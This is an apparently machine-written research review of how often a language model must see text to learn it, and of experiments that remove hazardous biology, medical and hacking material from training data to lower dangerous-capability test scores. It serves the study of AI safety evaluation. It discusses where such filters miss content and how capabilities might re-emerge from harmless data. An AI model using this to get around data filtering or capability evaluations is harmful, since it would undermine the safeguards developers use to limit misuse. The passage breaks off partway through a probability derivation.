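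Researchers can measure the effect of repetition by setting the counts themselves. If they randomly choose which facts appear 10 times and which appear 100 times, the two groups are equally hard on average, so the difference in the model's performance between them measures the effect of the extra copies. Some researchers train small models from scratch on invented facts, and others insert chosen texts into an ordinary training run. They can also balance the groups before training. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes splitting book excerpts into 12 groups, shown between 1 and 128 times, so that every group was about equally predictable to an earlier model.

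### How many exposures it takes to store a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models only on invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and sentence templates turned these details into text. A model can't guess random details, so the researchers could calculate from its predictions how many bits it had stored. One person's details come to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

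The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. At those rates, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the details of roughly 4 million people after 1,000 exposures and 2 million after 100. Models stored a great deal at both exposure counts, so neither is the minimum needed to learn a fact.

When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk text, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from the same 100 exposures. They needed 1,000 exposures to come within a factor of 1.3 of what they had stored from 100 without junk. When a special token was put before the useful text, 100 exposures gave half as much knowledge as they had without junk, so a model can learn which sources are worth remembering.

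Later work has revised these figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports thresholds in both model size and the share of the training mixture that contains the facts. The threshold frequency follows a power law in model size, so a threshold measured at one size doesn't carry over to another.

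### Forgetting between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learned and forgot individual facts. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, as exact copies or paraphrases. At each step, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to key phrases from the passages.

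Each exposure raised the probability within a few steps, and it then fell as the model trained on other text. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains after t steps, the decline roughly follows

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

The model therefore loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For a 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, the decay constant a was 0.25 after seeing exact copies of a sentence and 0.21 after seeing paraphrases.

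Chang and colleagues extended these lines to the point where none of the gain would remain, and proposed a "learnability threshold", a maximum interval between exposures to a fact. If the exposures are further apart than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. A fact with 100 evenly spaced exposures comes up every 10 billion tokens in a run of one trillion tokens, but only every 100 billion in a run of ten trillion, so the same count could be enough in the shorter run and too few in the longer one. The threshold also depends on the batch size, the number of sequences the model processes in each step. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter. These estimates are extrapolations, and Chang and colleagues expect the real threshold to differ between kinds of facts.

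A larger experiment confirms that other text dilutes the effect of a given number of copies. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens from DCLM. For each combination, it trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with insertions such as book passages, biographies and test questions. Each inserted text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized nearly every kind of text less well after 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion, so an evaluator should report the size of the corpus alongside any count. The larger model also needed fewer copies to memorize a text.

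### From one copy to many

In *Hubble*, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the tests for models trained on 100 billion tokens. The effect is usually small when a question appears only a few times. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) ran ten insertion experiments while training one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, after checking that the experiments barely affected one another. Repeating test questions 4 times raised the model's score on them by about 1 percentage point, and repeating them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

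The most precise measurement of a single exposure comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with the data in its original order, but replaced about 0.2 percent of the text chunks with their own documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's original, which trained on neither document.

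For 4,832 pairs of new documents, one exposure raised the log-probability of the inserted document by 0.0221 per token more than that of its partner. Since e^0.0221 is about 1.022, each token became about 2 percent more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 percent of pairs. For scientific papers from arXiv, an online archive, they also tested larger numbers of copies:

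| Copies of the paper | Gain in log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.159 |
| 16 | 0.328 |
| 32 | 0.726 |

Doubling the copies roughly doubled the gain, but in the trivia studies each doubling of the count added only a few points of accuracy. These results are compatible because the gain was measured in log-probability, not accuracy. A model's answer changes only when the right answer becomes more probable than the alternatives, and different facts reach that point at different counts. Accuracy can therefore rise gradually and flatten even while log-probability rises steadily.

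Papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became easier to predict, by 0.042 per token, presumably because the model had trained on so many other arXiv papers. This improvement is nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. Without the held-out partners, the researchers might have attributed an inserted paper's whole improvement to its single copy, which accounted for only about a third of it.

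### Early and late exposures

Wei and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter models that received the inserted texts during only part of the run. A model that saw them only in the first quarter had forgotten them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter remembered them better than a model that saw them throughout.

Banaei and colleagues found almost no relation between when a document appeared in training and how well the final model predicted it. In saved checkpoints, documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps produced a peak gain of 0.084, of which 21 percent remained at the end. Those inserted after step 20,000 produced a peak gain of only 0.022, but 82 percent of it remained, so both groups finished with a gain of about 0.018. Late exposures taught the model less because the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's weights,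 fell to zero over this stage, but they also had less time to fade. A similar balance might explain why a passage's position in the training order made no difference to memorisation in the Pythia models.

The learning rate can determine whether a model memorises early or late examples better. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes a fine-tuning experiment that planted each secret code eight times, either early, midway or late in training. With a constant learning rate, the median memorisation score rose from 3.7 for early codes to 13.3 for late ones. With a declining learning rate, it fell from 8.8 for early codes to 1.3 for late ones. An evaluator therefore shouldn't give late copies extra weight without knowing the learning-rate schedule.

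### Paraphrases and explanations

Studies have disagreed about whether paraphrases teach a fact better than exact copies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that paraphrasing raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. Chang and colleagues later found that exact copies produced larger immediate gains but faster forgetting, so the model ended up knowing the facts about as well as it did with paraphrases.

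Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trace the disagreement to batch size. They trained OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on new computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. With a batch size of 64, exact copies stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then made the model worse. Rotating between the original and nine paraphrases kept the model improving until about 40 exposures. With a batch size of 256, exact copies worked nearly as well as the rotation, probably because each batch contained more unrelated text, which reduced overfitting. Allen-Zhu and Li had used a batch size of 96, and Chang and colleagues had used 2,048.

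Explanations helped more than paraphrases. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. They used the same number of tokens about the documents in every version of the experiment. The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model that continued its original pretraining with a batch size of 1,024.

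| Text about the documents | Stated facts (%) | Inferences from the facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Originals only | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and explanations | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Explanations only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The explanations contained the tested phrases less often than the originals did, so anyone counting those phrases would have predicted the opposite result. Exact wording still mattered for some tests, such as completing sentences close to the originals, where the model trained only on explanations did worst. The advantage of explanations was small at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

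In *Hubble*, paraphrases also made some knowledge easier to retrieve. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled more details after training on many paraphrases of that person's biography than after training on the same number of exact copies. But training on paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help it answer the originals. In other studies, fine-tuning on reworded questions has raised scores sharply, so a few rewordings scattered through pretraining may have much less effect than repeated fine-tuning.

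### Matching the vocabulary of a test

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures exposure to a test's vocabulary. It compares the distribution of words in the test, Q, with their distribution in a training corpus, P, using unigram cross-entropy (UCE):

UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

The sum runs over every word w in the test, and the result is in bits. A lower value means the corpus uses the test's words in more similar proportions. An invented vocabulary of three words shows how it works:

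| Word | Share of the test (Q) | Share of corpus A | Share of corpus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| boils | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| pressure | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

For corpus A, the UCE is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. For corpus B, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. Corpus A matches the test exactly, so no corpus could score below 1.5. Real values are around 11 bits because tests contain thousands of different words.

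The researchers trained models from scratch on four corpora (C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText) at three sizes, from 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters. OpenWebText was large enough only for the smallest models. On all ten tests, corpora with a lower UCE tended to produce higher accuracy. But the corpora also differ in quality and genre, so this is still only a correlation.

To change the match within a single corpus, the researchers ranked DCLM's documents by how well they matched the combined vocabulary of seven tests. They trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on 70 billion tokens drawn from the best-matching 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of documents, or from all of them. Accuracy on the seven tests rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 points for each bit that UCE fell. For FineWeb-Edu, the gain was about 8 points per bit. UCE changed by much less than a full bit in practice.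 Keeping the best-matching 20 percent of FineWeb-Edu lowered it by 0.39 bits and raised accuracy by 2.7 points.

Accuracy on four other tests showed no consistent trend, which suggests that the selected documents helped on the chosen tests rather than improving the models in general. Copied test questions explain little of the effect, since removing documents that overlapped with the tests left 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain in one comparison on DCLM. But a document that shares a test's vocabulary usually shares its topics and style too, so the experiment doesn't show that the words themselves caused the improvement. The researchers treat the gains as an upper bound because they used the tests to choose the documents.

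A word-level measure doesn't capture word order or which words appear together. A corpus could contain "water", "3,000 metres" and "90 °C" in the right proportions without stating that water boils at 90 °C at that altitude. A low UCE for a biology test would show that the corpus uses vocabulary similar to the test's, but not that it contains the facts or methods the test requires. UCE also failed to rank the corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

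### From facts to multi-step skills

Repeating a worked solution may teach a model to recite it without teaching the method. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models of up to 344 million parameters on corpora containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. Models trained on up to 10 copies scored about the same as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum, but they fell back to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

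These models were probably too small to learn competition mathematics from any number of examples. Bordt and Pawelczyk used easier problems and more varied examples. They replaced 0.09 percent of their training text with synthetic school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model became much better at new problems of the same kind and solved some that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Of the four model sizes they tried, this ability appeared only at 546 million parameters and above.

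Seeing written instructions more often also did little to improve a model's ability to write procedures. In *How2Everything* (2026), Olmo 3 models saw how-to pages 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times during mid-training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, perplexity on the pages fell from 8.0 to 1.2, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Its score for writing the procedures described on those pages rose only modestly, and not with every increase in exposure. The model may already have learned how to do many of the tasks before mid-training.

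Curves for single facts are also hard to convert into success rates on long tasks. If a task requires the model to recall ten steps, and it recalls each one independently 80 percent of the time, it completes the task 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent of the time. Raising recall to 90 percent per step raises success to about 35 percent. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes may do much better than this calculation.

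### No universal minimum

A simplified calculation shows why no single number of exposures separates knowledge from ignorance. Suppose the answer to a question is one token and each exposure permanently adds g to its log-probability. Raising its probability from p₀ to p then takes

n = ln(p / p₀) / g

exposures. With g = 0.02, close to what Banaei and colleagues measured for a single exposure, going from 1 to 50 percent takes about 196 exposures. Starting from 25 percent, it takes only 35. If the model retains twice as much from each exposure, both numbers halve. Real answers won't follow this formula closely, since the measured gain is an average over whole documents and the experiment stopped at 32 copies. But the number needed clearly depends on what the model could already guess and how much it learns and retains from each exposure. These in turn depend on its size, the wording and timing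 of the text, and the rest of the corpus.

The number of exposures a model needs also depends on how the evaluator asks. After training on 16 copies of a biography, one 8-billion-parameter model in *Hubble* could identify a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. A model might also answer correctly without ever having seen the answer, for example by calculating the boiling point of water at 3,000 metres.

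Applying any of these counts to frontier models would be risky. Wei and colleagues' largest training run used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, which is already an older model. Larger models remember a text from fewer copies, but larger corpora dilute each copy, so we don't know whether a frontier model would need more exposures or fewer. Post-training adds further uncertainty. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through OLMo 2's full post-training recipe, 89 percent of the average effect survived, but frontier developers may use far more reinforcement learning. Assuming that the direction of the effects carries over, such as stronger memory with more copies, is safer than assuming that any particular threshold does. All of these experiments also used harmless text, whereas researchers studying hazardous knowledge have mostly removed text from the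 training data instead of adding copies.

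## Experiments that remove hazardous material from training

If a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge depends on specialised text, the score should fall when a developer trains the model without that text. Researchers can check this by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes the text. Because the experiment compares all of the text with none of it, it can't show how much each extra copy adds. However, it works on the tests evaluators use and doesn't require making a model more dangerous.

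### Models trained without the biology papers

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough experiment of this kind. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, and the last 50 billion, used in a mid-training stage, added scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer data.

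The filter has a keyword stage and a classifier stage. To build the keyword list, the researchers used a language model to extract scientific terms from about 15,000 papers in a collection that includes the sources of WMDP's biology questions. They kept 6,178 terms that were much more typical of those papers than of general biology. A training document with two or more of the terms goes to the classifier, a small model that scores how closely the text resembles the target papers. The researchers also trained the classifier on versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so it would detect the same knowledge on ordinary web pages.

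The "strong" filter uses the keyword stage alone and deletes every document it flags. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses both stages in mid-training. Models trained on filtered data trained twice on some of the remaining text, so every model trained on the same number of tokens. This avoids a weakness of Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment, in which the second model trained for fewer steps.

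The table shows percent accuracy. The "guessable" questions are those that three other language models answered from the options alone.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all 1,273 questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 questions, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
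| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models about 9 or 10. Filtering therefore removed about half of the margin, and the other half may not be knowledge of the answers. The three guessing models scored 27 to 34 percent on these questions without reading them, as calculated from their scores on the whole test. They are larger than the filtered models, but their results show that guessing can still raise scores on this subset.

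The fourth row of the table reports a version of the test that makes guessing harder. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored close to the 25 percent expected by chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36 percent. This is the study's best evidence that the score depends on exposure to specialised material.

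Filtering also lowered the models' scores on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points. Ruling out implausible options apparently takes some familiarity with the subject, so a correct guess doesn't always reflect test-taking skill alone. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. When the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, both gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed near 10 points.

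A failed experiment in the same study suggests that familiarity with a subject can raise a score. The researchers trained filtered models on biology documents that another model had deliberately filled with errors. They expected scores to fall further, but scores often rose. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the text made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them exploit patterns in the answer options.

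The filters had little effect on general ability. The average score over MMLU and three tests of commonsense reasoning and reading was 56.1 percent without a filter, 55.5 with the strong filter and 57.9 with the weak one. The researchers tested general biology separately, using high-school and college questions from MMLU, and they limit their claim of no net degradation to subjects other than biology.

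### Information in the prompt

Filtered models lack some stored facts, but they can still read and use those facts when a prompt supplies them. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers that the filter targets. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer.

A low score without tools can therefore understate what the same model could do with a search engine. It is less clear how much search would help with a real task. The researchers point out that a person could use the search tool directly, in which case the model may add little. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that human experts search their own field better than novices do. A model without the background knowledge might also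 search badly, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The researchers found this resistance to be more than ten times that of models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This is evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, since suppressed knowledge usually returns quickly with retraining.

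### Flag rates as frequency estimates

The strong filter removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. This percentage probably overstates the frequency of hazardous text, because the researchers designed the filter to remove too much rather than miss relevant documents. A news report about a flu outbreak, for example, could easily contain two of the 6,178 terms. Both filtering stages together used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

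The flag rate depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for removing a document | Pretraining (% flagged) | Mid-training (% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more keywords | 8.42 | 9.36 |
| Keywords, then a classifier score above 0.0105 | – | 4.96 |
| Keywords, then a classifier score above 0.5 | 0.94 | 2.02 |

The highest rate is nine times the lowest for the same pretraining text. The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.0105 removes even documents that the classifier rates as very unlikely to be relevant.

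Correcting the keyword rate for errors is harder than it looks. On a labelled test set, the keywords caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of the documents they flagged were relevant. Multiplying 8.42 percent by 0.44 would give 3.7 percent. That calculation is wrong, because more than a third of the test set was relevant, a far higher share than we would expect on the web. Many of the irrelevant documents were also difficult cases, such as general biology papers and web pages that the keywords had already flagged. The reported figures imply that the keywords wrongly flagged about 69 percent of the irrelevant documents in the test set. Putting those error rates into the correction used earlier for a language model judge gives

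(0.0842 − 0.69) / (0.98 − 0.69) ≈ −2.1

A share can't be negative, so the error rates from the test set don't apply to the corpus. To turn a flag rate into a frequency estimate, someone would have to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged documents from the corpus itself.

The training results also suggest that the keyword rate is too high. When the researchers used both stages throughout training, with the 0.0105 threshold, the filter kept many documents that the keywords alone would have deleted. Accuracy on the 868 questions was still about 35 percent, the same as with the strong filter, and accuracy with the options hidden was 25.7 percent, close to chance. The models apparently learned little about WMDP's questions from the extra documents that the strong filter removed. The researchers also released a model trained on data filtered at the 0.5 threshold but left it out of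 their main tests. Its score would help show whether most of the relevant knowledge comes from that 0.94 percent.

Even a perfect version of this filter would count text about the biology around WMDP, which is only a proxy for hazardous knowledge, rather than hazardous text. It would also count documents about a subject whether or not they supply an answer.

### Anthropic's filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. At the size they call medium, the model trained on filtered data answered 30.8 percent of WMDP questions correctly, compared with 33.7 percent for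 the model trained on unfiltered data.

They describe this as a 33 percent relative reduction, although the score fell by only 2.9 points. The larger figure compares the fall with the part of the score above chance. With four options, guessing gives 25 percent, so

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Dividing the drop by the whole score would count lucky guesses as knowledge and give 9 percent. With the same correction for guessing, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* cuts the above-chance score on all of WMDP's biology questions by 46 percent.

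The relative cut is unstable because the margin above chance is small. Chen and colleagues report each score as accurate to within 0.4 points. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the cut could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent. They also compared many filter settings on these tests before choosing one, so the reported trade-off may look slightly better than it would on new tests.

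Even the unfiltered model scored only 33.7 percent. If both models guessed at random whenever they couldn't recall an answer, the unfiltered model recalled about 12 percent of the answers and the filtered model about 8 percent. The experiment is evidence that specialised text contributes to the score, but it doesn't show how much filtering would lower the score of a model that recalled far more answers.

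At the chosen setting, the filter did not significantly reduce performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. When the filter was too aggressive, performance on chemistry and biology fell most, as we would expect because those subjects overlap with the material it targets.

A classifier that looks nearly perfect on synthetic documents could badly miscount the hazardous documents in a real corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they compared classifiers on examples written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. But when they used Sonnet to double-check the smaller model's flags, the resulting filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that real pretraining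 documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

### Filtering single tokens

Both studies removed whole documents, so a long page with one hazardous paragraph had to be deleted or kept in full. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They were partly motivated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from occasional French sentences quoted on English web pages. A count of French documents would have missed those sentences.

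The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous material because the models, which had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping closely related knowledge of biology. A classifier with 224 million parameters marked the medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu. One version of the method keeps those tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a placeholder, so the model is never exposed to them.

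Rathi and Radford measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimated how much compute (the amount of calculation used in training) an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest model, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning an unfiltered model would match it with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30 times.

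Prediction improves slowly as compute grows, so a modest difference in prediction can correspond to a very large difference in compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less medicine. The exam results are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

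The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. Filtered models still became better at predicting medical text as they got larger, but unfiltered models improved faster, so the gap widened. If this trend continued, removing specialised text would have a larger effect on frontier models than on small ones.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Wei and colleagues' experiment with planted texts offers some support for this, since their larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a text. Rathi and Radford also randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. For an exposure estimate, the difference between a little leftover text and none could therefore matter more than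 the difference between a lot and a little.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it compared two versions of the model on an in-house test of turning recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with hacking-related material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent. The predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent.

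What that comparison shows depends on which stage of training the data was removed from. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) refers to the "training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments", which could include pretraining data. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports more specifically that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security content in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general coding tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so Moonshot built it on the existing model instead of repeating the pretraining.

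Both versions therefore started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned from security text. The comparison measures the effect of extra security data late in training, so it can't show how well a model would do if its developer had removed security text from the beginning, as the biology studies did with biology text.

The 9.5-point loss can look large or small. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent, and a model that already solves nine tasks in ten has little room to show the benefit of more data. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 points over Kimi K3, and the released version kept 48 of them, more than four-fifths of the improvement.

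Maier also notes that the model had three attempts at each task, which makes it look more reliable than it is. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 90.5 percent over three attempts would correspond to about 54 percent on a single attempt, and 81 percent to about 43. Tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide, but a 9.5-point difference over three attempts can correspond to a larger difference on a single attempt.

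Moonshot gives no details of its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much material it removed or how much it missed. General coding data often includes bug reports and fixes, some of which concern security. If many of the security-related ones remained, the 81 percent would partly reflect exposure to specialised material that the filter missed.

### Specialised facts and overlapping skills

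One reading of these experiments is that a model needs exposure to specialised facts to learn them, but can acquire skills that overlap with ordinary programming even when the hazardous material is removed. There is good reason to expect this, because a model can't work out a person's birthplace from general principles, and many of WMDP's questions are about findings that somebody had to discover in a laboratory. Finding a flaw in a program draws on skills that any programmer practises, such as reading unfamiliar code, running it and working out why it fails.

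But the experiments differ in several other ways:

| Experiment | Parameters | Stage filtered | Test | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter, 868 questions | 6.9 billion | All of training | Multiple choice | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues | Undisclosed | Pretraining | Multiple choice | 67% |
| Rathi and Radford, medical exams | 1.8 billion | Pretraining | Multiple choice | Close to none |
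| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nearly 3 trillion | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Working attacks | 90% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If larger models need fewer examples, it might have learned to hack from a small amount of security text, and it might retain more biology than the smaller models did after the same filtering. Rathi and Radford measured a trend in the opposite direction, but only up to 1.8 billion parameters. Model size alone could therefore explain the difference between the biology and hacking results, and nobody has filtered both subjects from models of the same size.

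The earlier pretraining is a second possible explanation, but it wasn't enough by itself, because Kimi K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks. The released K3.1 Pro reached 81 percent after further training from which Moonshot had removed security data. If the removal was reasonably complete, general training must account for most of the gain. That training may have taught the model new skills, or it may have taught it to use security knowledge it already had. In the second case, the score would still depend on exposure to security data during the earlier pretraining.

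Kimi K3's results are also evidence against the idea that programming skill is enough. In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, the model reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 fully succeeded on none of 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser component, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest models.

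The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that missing data could explain why a model with strong general scores did so badly. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, those outputs would include plenty of programming but little about attacks. If this explains the result, specialised training data is essential, but nobody outside Moonshot can inspect the data to check the accusation. K3.1 Pro's result is evidence against this explanation, because that model improved by 48 points without security data in its later training. Both results would make sense if general ability helps with attacks only above a fairly high level, which Kimi K3 did not reach.

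Results for scientific knowledge are also mixed. Casper and colleagues cite filtering that had little effect on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and another study in which filtering niche science topics failed to give lasting protection. They suggest that success may depend on details of the filter, which developers often don't publish. In the studies they review, filtering works best when it removes text about a whole scientific or engineering domain, and less well at preventing simple tendencies such as toxic language. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model can show such tendencies without precise knowledge.

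The evidence that specialised exposure matters for WMDP-style facts is fairly strong, because two groups trained matched models from scratch and both saw scores fall. The evidence that hacking skills persist without such exposure is much weaker, because it comes from one model and the filter left the earliest and largest stage of training unchanged.

An experiment with harmless material could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could remove all text about a programming skill, such as writing compilers, from one model's pretraining data, and the same amount of text about an obscure branch of history from another's. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether removal reduces the programming skill less than it reduces knowledge of the history, and whether the difference depends on scale.

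### Dangerous skills from harmless data

Even a filter that removed every dangerous document might not prevent a model from learning a dangerous skill. For example, if a developer deleted every page that mentions boiling at altitude, the model could still learn the two steps of the boiling question from separate pages and combine them. A search of its training data would find no page that contains the answer.

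Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities could emerge from text that passes a filter. They cite earlier research in which models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data. Dai and colleagues saw a simple version of this in grammar, where small models learned much about the tested pattern from sentences that did not contain it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier, which looks for medical knowledge, may miss text that improves a model's medical ability without containing such knowledge.

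The removal experiments offer only limited reassurance. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models scored near chance with the options hidden, so they evidently couldn't reconstruct most of the missing facts from the biology that remained. But the models were small and answered without written reasoning, and most WMDP questions test single facts, which are hard to derive from other information. A large model that reasons for thousands of tokens about a practical problem has many more chances to combine harmless information. Casper and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish how much innocuous data this would take, how good the data would have to be, and how both requirements change as models grow.

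## How exposure should change the reading of a dangerous capability result

An evaluator who has estimated a model's exposure still has to decide what the estimate changes, and that depends on the question behind the test. There are three:

1. Can the model supply this hazardous knowledge now?
2. Can it solve new problems of the same kind?
3. Does it help a person more than a search engine would?

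A correct and dangerous answer is equally useful to the person who receives it whether the model memorised it or worked it out, so high exposure doesn't make the answer less dangerous. But recall alone can explain a pass on an item with high exposure, so the pass is weaker evidence that the model can solve new problems. High exposure also suggests that the material is public, in which case the person might have found it without the model.

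Developers' risk thresholds divide along similar lines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates its High and Critical levels in a similar way. Published knowledge is part of the danger from known weapons, so a correct answer in that category should still count even if the model has seen it before. A new weapon has no published instructions to recall, so passing well-exposed items is little evidence of whether a model meets that threshold.

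### What one pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model has a general skill, such as working out boiling points from air pressure. If the model has the skill, it works out the answer to a given item with probability a. With or without the skill, it recalls the answer with probability r, independently of whether it works the answer out.

A model without the skill passes with probability r. A model with the skill fails only if both routes fail, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r). Dividing the second probability by the first shows how much a pass should multiply the odds that the model has the skill. The same division for failures gives the other factor:

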